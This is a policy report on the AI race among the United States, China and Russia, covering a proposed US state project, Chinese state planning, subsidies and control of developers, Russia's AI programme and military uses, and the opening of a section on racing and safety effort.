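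The main argument for such a project is security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that ordinary companies could not protect their most valuable secrets from foreign intelligence services. A state project could vet its staff, keep its work on isolated networks and guard its buildings. It could also end the race among American companies. With no domestic rival close behind, its managers could use more of the lead over China for safety work, and officials answerable to voters would decide when to continue.

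A government can improve security without running the research, by sharing intelligence about attacks, setting security standards and testing a company's defences. A merger would also take time. With a lead of only six or seven months, stopping work for half a year to reorganise would use up nearly all the time the merger was supposed to provide.

An open American bid for AGI could also alarm China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would respond to a project meant to give one country lasting dominance, perhaps by sabotaging it or starting their own. The United States could not easily hide the project, because the data centres would be enormous. A private race can cause similar fears, but a government project would make it harder for American leaders to deny a military purpose.

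Secrecy would protect a project from spies, but it would also limit useful criticism. Independent researchers could not examine its models, and employees who saw a danger would have fewer legal ways to warn the public. Competing companies at least have reasons to look for one another's mistakes.

The most serious objection to a single project is that one group of officials could control an extremely powerful system while no one else in the country had a comparable one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought tentatively concluded in 2024 that a single Western project would probably be a mistake, mainly for this reason. Courts and Congress could limit the danger if they had full access to the project, but secrecy would make oversight harder. The June directive and the Pentagon's blacklist show that officials are already willing to use strong powers against a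 developer while explaining little. Both weaken the case for giving the same officials a monopoly, unless Congress first creates better checks.

Current policy is far from merging the AI companies with the government. The administration has ruled out mandatory licensing and relies on companies to regulate themselves, though it reserves the power to intervene.

### How American the lead is

The companies are based in the United States but depend on Taiwanese chips and partly on foreign investors. OpenAI and its partners are building a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, where they will depend on another government for electricity and physical security.

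Many of their researchers come from abroad too, though some are now American citizens. If the June directive had lasted, it would have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from its best models. The company would have had to move them to other work or lose them, perhaps to a foreign competitor.

Foreign customers help pay for the next generation of models. The Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, for example, plans to give Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. If such customers expect the US government to cut them off without warning, they have a reason to keep an open-weight Chinese model as a backup.

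American leadership in frontier AI is national mainly in a legal sense. The US government can stop an American company from serving users abroad much more easily than it can replace the foreign workers, suppliers and customers the company depends on.

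## How the Chinese state directs AI development

The Chinese government has more power over AI companies than the US government does, but it rarely tells a company which model to build. It sets goals for the whole economy, pays for some of the computing power and research, and controls what chatbots tell the public. Developers decide how to build their models, and China's best ones come from companies rather than state institutes.

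### From central plan to model

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI strategy in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists the strategy's goals for three dates.

| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries | Technical goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan | Keep pace with the most advanced countries |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan | Lead the world in some technologies |
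| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation |

The sums are targets for the size of the industry, not promises of government spending. China's industry ministry put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which would beat the 2030 target five years early. But the ministry decides which companies to count, and the total is a poor measure of how good their models are.

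Progress on the technical goals has been mixed. According to the 2017 plan, China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents, and it now leads in both. But soon after 2020 it had fallen well behind in general-purpose models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*).

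A later policy, AI Plus, mainly promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. The government announced it in 2024, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2025), and the State Council issued detailed instructions in August 2025. The instructions cover science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Their main targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

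The targets are percentages of an unspecified total. Smart devices include AI-equipped phones, computers and cars, so China could get much of the way to 70% through ordinary sales of new products. For comparison, the official internet research centre, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population.

The 15th Five-Year Plan sets China's priorities for 2026 to 2030. The legislature passed it in March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. The English text in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* calls for better AI chips, a national computing network and new training datasets. It also encourages public bodies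 to buy or lease computing power. The chapters on AI contain no budget and no target for how capable Chinese models should become.

Ministries turn these documents into plans for their own sectors. The *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (CSET), for example, applies the AI Plus instructions to schools and universities. Provinces and cities write plans too, partly to attract companies. Anhui province helped run a national AI competition in 2023 that drew more than 300 teams. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) reports that winners could receive subsidies worth millions of dollars if they moved their projects to Anhui.

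### Where the public money goes

Much of the state's support comes as investment or loans. Government guidance funds had put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms by 2023. In 2025, the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. Bank of China alone promised 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years for companies in the AI supply chain. Companies have to repay bank loans, so these promises are worth much less to them than grants of the same size.

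The loan figures also cover far more than frontier AI, because most technology firms do not train general-purpose models. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that some banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%, and that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025.

Local governments help more directly with computing power. A company with a computing voucher rents chips from an approved data centre, and the government pays part of the bill. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers, along with 400 million yuan to help companies pay for models and data. A technology park near Beijing offers its companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Enikos. Such help can keep a start-up going, but Shanghai's vouchers were worth only about half of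 one percent of what OpenAI spent on computing power in 2025.

The state also shapes the market through its purchases. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management told DigiChina that the finance ministry had proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. A Chinese product priced at 100 yuan would then count as costing 80, less than a foreign product priced at 90.

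Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Huawei's chips appear to need over 60% more power than Nvidia's for the same work, but with electricity at half price, running them would cost about 20% less in power than running Nvidia chips at full price. The subsidies could therefore remove one of the main costs of switching to Chinese chips.

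Z.ai adapted its GLM models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the new Five-Year Plan was final, because public-sector customers increasingly expected it. Alibaba's cloud business has supplied hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, and more than 400 clients use its clusters of Chinese chips. Regulators have also privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, so Sun understates the pressure in concluding that the state shapes incentives and does not order firms to use particular chips.

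This way of spending also produces waste. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether they had enough power or customers. Many agencies and state companies also run their own small data centres, which use scarce chips less efficiently than large cloud providers do.

The central government has tried to restrain the rush. In October 2026, the Communist Party and the cabinet issued guidelines warning against bubbles and "swarm-like" investment in high technology, according to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). Officials responsible for large losses from blind investment will be held to account. Under the guidelines, officials must also carry out AI Plus in full, so they face pressure both to invest and to avoid mistakes.

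Qian argues that foreign observers often mistake Chinese plans for achievements. The voucher schemes and data centres are real, but no published account links particular subsidies to better frontier models. Chinese models might have advanced almost as quickly without some of those subsidies.

### Who builds the models and who owns them

Alibaba is one of the large technology firms that can pay for frontier research with money from their other businesses. It is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and a group of senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, can nominate most of its directors. In February 2025 it said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. Around the same time, the state set up a national AI investment fund with about 60 billion yuan. Alibaba's Qwen models have repeatedly been among China's best.

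The leading start-ups also make models near the frontier, but their owners differ:

- DeepSeek was partly state-owned by 2026, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which attributes its valuation partly to an expectation that the state will support it.
- Moonshot has relied on private investors. Alibaba reported in 2024 that it owned about 36% of the company, though later investment has probably reduced that share.
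- Z.ai sold shares to investment companies owned by several cities in 2025 and then listed in Hong Kong, as Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) recounts.

A private start-up can have a city government or a rival among its shareholders. The label "private" describes who manages a company day to day better than it describes who could put pressure on it.

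State-backed institutes do important research but have fallen behind the leading companies in general-purpose AI and no longer build China's strongest models. The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), which the science ministry and the city of Beijing helped found in 2018, released Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020 with support from the city, makes the Intern family of open-weight models, including some for scientific research.

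The institutes have helped those companies in other ways. BAAI gave researchers experience with very large models before most Chinese investors were interested in such models. Tang Jie, who led its work on Wu Dao, also founded Z.ai, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin contributed to the project.

The Chinese government wants companies to take more of the lead in developing technology. Ben Murphy of CSET told DigiChina that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from state universities and institutes in China than in the United States, and that companies often fail to use them. The Five-Year Plan promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical methods, partners and spending within state-funded projects, and a larger part in national decisions on technology. Murphy considers the plan aspirational but short on details, such as which companies would get access to state scientific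 data.

### How the state controls private companies

Content rules affect every public chatbot. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The services must uphold "core socialist values". By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 of them.

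A 2024 technical standard says companies should test their models with at least 2,000 questions to check whether the answers are acceptable, and at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model has to refuse at least 95% of those 500 or more questions. DeepSeek's chatbot, for instance, refuses to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) describes the rules as a way to make chatbots echo the Party's positions and protect social stability.

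Releasing models openly weakens this control outside China. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the original avoided, then published the altered model.

Small state shareholdings known as "golden shares" can also give the government far more influence than their size suggests. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received the right to appoint one of its three directors. The size of the state's stake in DeepSeek therefore matters less than whether it comes with similar rights.

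Communist Party organisations also operate inside private companies. Party rules require a branch in any organisation with at least three Party members. In 2018, after regulators closed a popular ByteDance joke app, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen Party work in the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The episode shows how the Party can influence content, but there is little public evidence about how company branches affect decisions on training frontier models.

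Some AI researchers in China face limits on foreign travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal secrets or be arrested. The Information reported the same month that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

The Chinese state pushes companies to use domestic chips through subsidies and official warnings, such as those against buying Nvidia's H20 and H200. Companies that obeyed gave up better chips to keep good relations with officials.

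The government can also block deals with foreigners. In 2020 it placed recommendation algorithms under export control while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, which gave Beijing a veto over the sale. In 2026 it used similar powers against Meta's agreement to buy Manus, an AI agent company founded in China that had moved to Singapore. Regulators opened a review in January and in April ordered the parties to undo the deal. Moving a company's headquarters abroad may therefore not free it from Chinese control.

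The state can discipline a company without owning shares in it. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before trading was due to begin. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April for abusing its market power. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told DigiChina that China often lets a new industry grow with few restrictions and intervenes when problems become visible. Sudden changes can frighten investors, so the government has a reason to limit its interventions in AI companies that need private money.

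The American government can also act suddenly, as it did when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. But Anthropic could criticise that decision publicly and go to court over its separate exclusion from defence work. A Chinese company that did the same would risk a great deal and could expect little help from courts under Party leadership.

### Whether Beijing is racing to build AGI

Many American arguments against slowing down AI development assume that China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls this misleading and says Chinese policy prioritizes long-term development. But the Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has become a central goal for China.

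The main policy documents give most weight to spreading AI through the economy. The AI Plus targets measure AI use, and GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* finds the same priority in the Five-Year Plan. China's population is ageing and shrinking, so leaders want robots to replace retiring workers and AI tools to improve medical care in poorer areas. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS says the speech reflects high hopes that AI in robots and other machines will increase growth.

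Official interest in AGI has nevertheless increased. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. The plan asks developers to explore "pathways towards general AI" while working on agents, robots and other technologies. The online essay *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that this reference takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. The writer Johanna Costigan told DigiChina that the government's 2026 work report did not mention AGI. She added that the Chinese term emphasises a system with many uses, whereas American definitions usually compare AI with human intelligence.

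The plan's language on chips is much stronger. It promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and several other fields, but AI models are not on the list. MIT FutureTech describes the measures as supporting China's bid to lead in AI. They do so indirectly, but the plan's most urgent language is about the country's dependence on foreign technology.

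The Jamestown Foundation bases its case on a longer record. The 2017 strategy included research on general AI. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore the unknown frontiers of the field, and in April 2025 he told senior Party leaders to seize the advantage in AI. The city of Beijing helped found BIGAI, an institute for general AI, in 2020 and published measures to promote AGI in 2023. Shanghai followed with its own programme in 2025. A CSET study of AI in Wuhan describes another state-backed effort, which aims to reach AGI through systems that learn by interacting with their surroundings.

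Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The remarks by Xi that the Jamestown Foundation quotes do not mention AGI, so the link to AGI is an inference. The foundation also cites an industry ministry meeting on "general large models", but that is the ordinary Chinese term for general-purpose models such as Qwen. Beijing's AGI measures mostly promised computing power, data and research funding, which a city would also provide if it only wanted better commercial models. BIGAI is stronger evidence because its stated aim is to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans, but supporting an institute that studies AGI does not show that China is in a national race to build it first.

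Several company leaders have stated goals more ambitious than the official plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he wants to create AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Tencent's Yao Shunyu said his personal goal was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to a CNBC report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). In January 2026, Z.ai and Tsinghua held a summit called AGI-Next, which also had speakers from Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

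Chinese companies do not all agree on when AGI will arrive or how to define it. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has predicted that it will not arrive before 2034. Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. By that definition, developing AGI partly overlaps with spreading AI through the economy, because a better general-purpose model can do more jobs. Companies that sell such a model can also use the revenue for further research.

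ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate about the beliefs of officials, laboratories and investors. Decisions about scarce chips are probably better evidence, because they force the government to choose between goals. If leaders expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a decisive advantage within a few years, they would have good reason to:

- accept every advanced foreign chip they could get, even at the expense of domestic chipmakers
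- concentrate computing power in one or two very large training projects
- stop developers from publishing their best models

So far, Beijing has mostly not acted as if it were racing to build AGI. It turned away H200 chips despite the country's shortage of advanced chips. China still has many competing developers, and the government's plans support open-weight models and cheaper computing for small companies. This is strong evidence against a race to reach AGI within two or three years, but weaker evidence about the 2030s, because a government preparing for a longer contest might accept a shortage now to build an independent chip industry.

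The plan calls for studying the construction of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. If the state reserved such a cluster for one developer and required that developer to keep its models secret, an AGI race would become a much better explanation of its AI policy. A cluster that rented computing power to many firms would fit the economic plan. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* considers full nationalisation as one of three possible futures for Chinese AI, but the government has not announced such a policy.

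Other evidence fits both readings. Travel limits could protect AGI research or ordinary trade secrets, and the state's investment in DeepSeek could support a race or rescue a useful company. According to Mint, the internet regulator has warned that future AI systems might seek power and compete with humans for control, but a government can fear such systems whether or not it is trying to build them.

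The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that the Chinese government puts economic use and independence from American technology first, while supporting AGI research as a longer-term option. Some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI sooner. The government could change course quickly because it can already direct chips, money and staff towards a single project. On a visit to the technology park near Beijing in February 2026, Xi called for full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings.

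### Military use and civilian laboratories

The 2017 strategy called for civil-military integration, meaning that civilian and military researchers would share facilities and technology. It projected wide use of AI in national defence by 2025. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their goal as "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps process information, control weapons and make decisions.

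Public purchasing records show that the PLA is trying to buy such systems. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of CSET examined more than 2,800 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State defence companies and research institutes were among the largest suppliers, but many frequent winners were newer firms that reported no state ownership. The armed forces therefore draw broadly on civilian industry. The records exclude secret contracts and rarely show how well a system worked after delivery.

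The PLA has also shown interest in general-purpose models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a series of military tenders had mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle using DeepSeek's technology. In 2024 Reuters described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool that researchers linked to the PLA had built on Meta's Llama. Tenders, prototypes and research papers show what the PLA wants to do, but they do not prove that its units rely on a model in combat or that a chatbot helps commanders choose targets.

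ChatBIT also shows why military use of a model is weak evidence that its developer cooperated. Meta had not authorised the use, but the PLA-linked researchers could download the weights without asking. Military users can download DeepSeek's open-weight models in the same way. A contract, joint research or staff working on a military project would be better evidence of a direct relationship.

The US government says some civilian developers have links to the Chinese military. In January 2025, it put Z.ai on its export blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise the military, and it added BAAI two months later. Both organisations rejected the accusation. The published notices gave little detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether the alleged work involved frontier models or more general research.

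According to Enikos, the exhibition hall at the park Xi visited also displayed military and civilian technology together, with chips designed for nuclear missiles near brain implants for paralysed patients. The missile chips show that some companies in the park do military work, but not that AI models control nuclear weapons.

Chinese and American developers both sell AI to their armed forces, and OpenAI, Google and others have Pentagon contracts, but Chinese companies are less free to refuse. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a company that turned down the PLA would still depend on the same state for licences, computing power and permission to deal with foreigners. No leading Chinese model developer has publicly set limits on military use in the way Anthropic did.

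## Russia's state programme

In September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin told students that the country leading in AI would rule the world and warned against anyone gaining a monopoly, according to the Associated Press's *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017). But on 26 November 2026, he said at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference in Moscow, that having even the latest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, according to *IN BRIEF* by the state news agency TASS.

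Events so far fit the second statement better. American companies have led for years, but their lead has not stopped Chinese developers from following within months or Russia from fighting in Ukraine. This is weak evidence about the future, because nobody has yet had a long lead with a far more capable system. Putin also had a motive to play down the value of leading, since Russia is not close to the lead. He told the same audience that the most advanced models needed huge investments and might never make money, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

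### Strategy, companies and law

Putin approved Russia's first national AI strategy in October 2019 through Decree No. 490. Its goals included "leading positions in the world" in AI, and one of its principles was technological sovereignty, meaning a preference for Russian technology. The strategy also covered research into "strong" AI that could solve many kinds of problems as a person does, though it warned that such systems could be harmful. The decree called for federal funding until 2030 but set no amount.

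The revised strategy of February 2024 acknowledged shortages of computing power, skilled staff and innovative research. It aimed to raise annual sales of AI services from 12 billion roubles in 2022 to at least 60 billion, or about $656 million, by 2030, TASS reported. OpenAI's annualised revenue is already nearly 40 times that target. The government also wants the use of AI in other industries to add over 11 trillion roubles ($136 billion) to the economy by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *Kremlin launches new push for domestic AI development*. Putin now proposes extending the strategy to 2036 and adding a national action plan.

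The bank Sber is at the centre of the programme. The government signed an agreement of intent with it on developing AI, and teaching material from Moscow State University lists this agreement beside the 2019 strategy. Yandex, the main alternative, has no majority state owner. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors. The parent kept some foreign operations, renamed itself Nebius and now rents out AI computing power from Amsterdam, so part of what Yandex built now serves Western customers.

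In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission to coordinate AI policy. Its tasks include assessing the risks of AI and finding uses for it in defence. Its members include the defence minister, the director of the FSB security service, a former head of Yandex, and Herman Gref, the chief executive of Sber, according to Meduza's *Искусственный интеллект в России будут развивать главы ФСБ и Минобороны* (2026). Gref's seat gives the bank a say in policy from which it benefits. Dmitry Grigorenko, one of the commission's first two co-chairs, lost his post as deputy prime minister in October and joined Sber's management board in November, according to Expert's *Владимир Путин включил Дмитрия Чернышенко в комиссию по развитию ИИ* (2026).

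The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law on support for AI on 8 July 2026, according to its official notice. Kommersant's *Интеллектуальные чтения* (2026) describes two categories of model that the law creates:

- A sovereign model is one that a Russian company develops at every stage and runs only on Russian infrastructure.
- A national model is largely the work of a Russian company but can contain open-source components.

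Both must respect "traditional spiritual and moral values", and the government can decide where organisations may use only these models. Their developers qualify for state support and access to government data, according to RB.ru's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026). RB.ru expected that, if Putin signed the law, most of it would take effect in September 2026 and the rules on model categories in March 2027. Information systems already in use would have until September 2032 to switch to Russian models if they keep their data in Russia.

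The second category is a compromise made out of necessity. A Russian company could adapt a Chinese open-weight model and still qualify as the maker of a national model, depending on how officials interpret "largely".

Few public figures on spending are available. In October 2025, Hungary's Wigner Research Centre reported a figure of half a trillion roubles for the "data economy" project. That is about $6 billion, well under half of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025, and it also has to cover fast internet access across Russia.

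### How far behind Russia is

The estimates that put China four to seven months behind do not cover Russia. In late 2025, the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of the voting website Arena, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. It ranked below even older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, although Russian developers should have their greatest advantage in Russian. This ranking does not measure how many months behind the model is.

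Sber has since updated GigaChat. Gref said in November 2026 that the new version was approaching leading Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, according to Glavcom's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. This is a developer's claim, not an independent measurement. It is also vague, because DeepSeek's V3.2 and its V4 Pro update of August 2026 are nearly nine ECI points apart, which is more than seven months of progress at the frontier.

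Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks Russia 28th of 36 countries, and an index by Tortoise Media ranks it 31st. These rankings combine factors like talent and investment, so they do not measure the quality of GigaChat or Yandex's models. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who now works in London, told the Wall Street Journal that Russia was "years behind". This is a judgement rather than a calculation, but the evidence on chips, money and people makes it plausible.

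Chips are probably the tightest limit on Russia's programme. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea banned exports of advanced chips to Russia in 2022, and by 2024 its recorded imports of AI chips were 84% below their pre-war level. Trend's *Putin nariadil návrat k písacím strojom*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Sber had obtained about 9,000 graphics processors since the invasion, while Microsoft bought almost 500,000 in 2024 alone. Smugglers can bring in some chips, but rarely enough of one kind for a large cluster. Russian chipmakers aim to produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030, a technology that TSMC introduced in 2011.

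Yandex's three supercomputers had 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips when the company presented them in 2021, equal in computing power to about 1,200 H100s. Huawei's Horinger site has nearly 70 times as much. Yandex may have added other chips since, but sanctions would make it hard to buy enough to close that gap.

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres in four days, including the one at Sasovo that houses two of the supercomputers. Later strikes damaged a Sber data centre and AI hub in Balakovo and a centre in St Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte, according to *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express. Yandex restored most of its cloud services within days, but it has not disclosed how much AI hardware it lost, and smoke alone can ruin chips.

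The damaged sites held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, and repairs could take up to six months, according to Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*, which relays The Moscow Times. 24hod.sk's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt* puts Russia's total capacity at only about 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China. These totals cover data centres of every kind, so they are a poor guide to how many AI chips each country has.

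Russia has ample energy, but about 80% of its data centres are in Moscow and St Petersburg, where the electricity grids are near their limits. Putin has approved a programme to build data centres in Kuzbass and Yakutia. These coal regions are far from the front, and their disused mines could shelter the data centres. The new buildings would protect chips from drones, but Russia would still have to obtain the chips.

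Russia has also lost many of the people who could make better use of its chips. Officials say at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and did not return, and Trend puts the loss at about a tenth of the technology workforce. Anna Fedosova, who worked in the Russian technology sector and now runs a company in Prague, estimates that 70% to 80% of the best AI workers have left, though no independent count supports her figure.

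Those who remain have little money to work with. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, and OpenAI raised roughly 200 times as much. The investor Stepan Gershuni told the New York Times that a serious competitor to the leading models would cost billions or tens of billions of dollars, which Russian businesses do not have.

Developers save much of that cost by starting from foreign models. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its T-pro models on Alibaba's Qwen, for example. Many Russian companies use American or Chinese models as they are, despite official talk of sovereignty. Russia therefore has access to better AI than it can build, so the models its developers produce are a poor guide to what its government could do with AI.

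### Weapons, hacking and propaganda

A drone can find a tank without a frontier model. It normally depends on a radio link to its pilot, which the enemy can jam. A small image-recognition program on board can keep following a target after the link breaks, and a more advanced one can choose the target itself. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. Its computer was a small Chinese unit with an Nvidia chip made for robots and other small devices. Export controls designed around data centres do little to stop such parts, which have many civilian uses.

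Ukraine has also warned that Russia is developing drones that could attack in coordinated swarms up to 62 miles (100 km) away, according to Digital Watch. Ukraine has an interest in alerting its allies to Russian weapons, and descriptions of captured or planned drones do not show how often they choose the right target. But the war gives Russia a constant supply of combat footage for training and immediate results from every change, which few AI developers have. It also gives Russia an incentive to use a system before anyone knows how reliably it distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

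Russian hackers have used other countries' models in attacks. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found a program called LAMEHUG that sent written instructions to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face. The model replied with computer commands, which the program ran to collect documents from the victim's machine. CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The commands were simple enough that a person could have written them in advance, so LAMEHUG looks more like an experiment than a major gain in ability.

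Hugging Face could have cut off that program, but it could not cut off a copy of the model on a Russian computer. Russia has enough chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3, although training one takes many thousands. So however poor GigaChat is, the cyber capabilities of Russia's intelligence services can be only slightly further behind the frontier than those of the best open-weight models. Russia is also exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Putin said at AI Journey that specialists were calling October 2026 a "black October" because of a surge in these attacks.

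The results of Russian propaganda are harder to measure. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had closed the accounts of two Russian operations that had used its models to write comments and translate articles. It said neither had reached many people. Another operation, the Pravda network, publishes millions of articles, possibly so that chatbots will absorb them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* found disinformation in only 5% of answers and suggested that chatbots mainly cite Pravda when better sources are missing. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of questions.

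### Nuclear forces and votes

Russia has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, the world's largest arsenal. If its leaders feared that American AI could locate their submarines and mobile launchers, they might disperse weapons or plan to fire sooner in a crisis. They might also automate more of their warning and command systems to respond faster, which would leave officers less time to recognise a false alarm. Russia still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. Russia did not join the United States, Britain and France when they promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, or the American and Chinese presidents when they made a similar statement in 2024.

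Russia can also obstruct international rules. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution is not binding. The main treaty talks on these weapons, in Geneva, work by consensus, so Russia alone can block an agreement. It also has a veto in the UN Security Council. Putin insists that Russia must set the safety requirements for its own models, which leaves little room for foreign inspectors.

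Russia's weakness as a developer would, however, make it simpler for the United States and China to slow frontier development together. Russia could not overtake them for years, though it could still use whatever they had already published.

### Cooperation with China and its limits

At the start of 2025, Putin ordered the government and Sber to work with China on AI research. Trade shows how one-sided the relationship is. According to a Wall Street Journal analysis, China and Hong Kong supplied 22% of Russia's imports of graphics processors and other advanced parts in 2021 and 92% in 2024. But total imports fell by 84%, and if that figure covers the same goods and years, Russia bought about a third less from China and Hong Kong in 2024 than in 2021. China became the dominant supplier mainly because other suppliers left. Some of the goods may be American chips passing through Hong Kong.

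China has little reason to give Russia much more. It is short of advanced chips itself, and its companies risk American sanctions if they supply Russia. Gref complained in September that Russian developers were not competing on equal terms with Chinese ones, who he said had practically no limits on capacity. He probably meant power and buildings rather than chips.

Moscow is also wary. In November, Putin warned against foreigners who could press a "button" and stop Russian systems from working, and against models that teach Russians foreign values. Both warnings apply to Chinese technology as much as to American. A downloaded model has no such button, but Russia would still depend on Chinese companies to publish newer models.

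Xi stressed international cooperation on AI when he met Putin in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Putin and Trump meet in Shenzhen, their first talks since Alaska summit*. Trump joined them the next day for the first three-way summit of the countries' leaders. DNA India's *APEC Summit 2026* (2026) had listed AI among the expected subjects, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that the leaders' public remarks focused on nuclear arms and wars. They may have discussed AI in private, but there is no public sign of a three-way agreement on it, and the incident channel still links only Washington and Beijing.

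## How a race changes the effort spent on safety

A developer in a race can save time by doing less safety work, and its rivals may then do less too to keep up. Researchers study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no participant can do better by changing only its own choice, even if the result is bad for everyone. The models below are too simple to predict the real chance of a disaster, but they help show when competitors cut back on safety and when they can slow down together.

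### How much safety a lead allows

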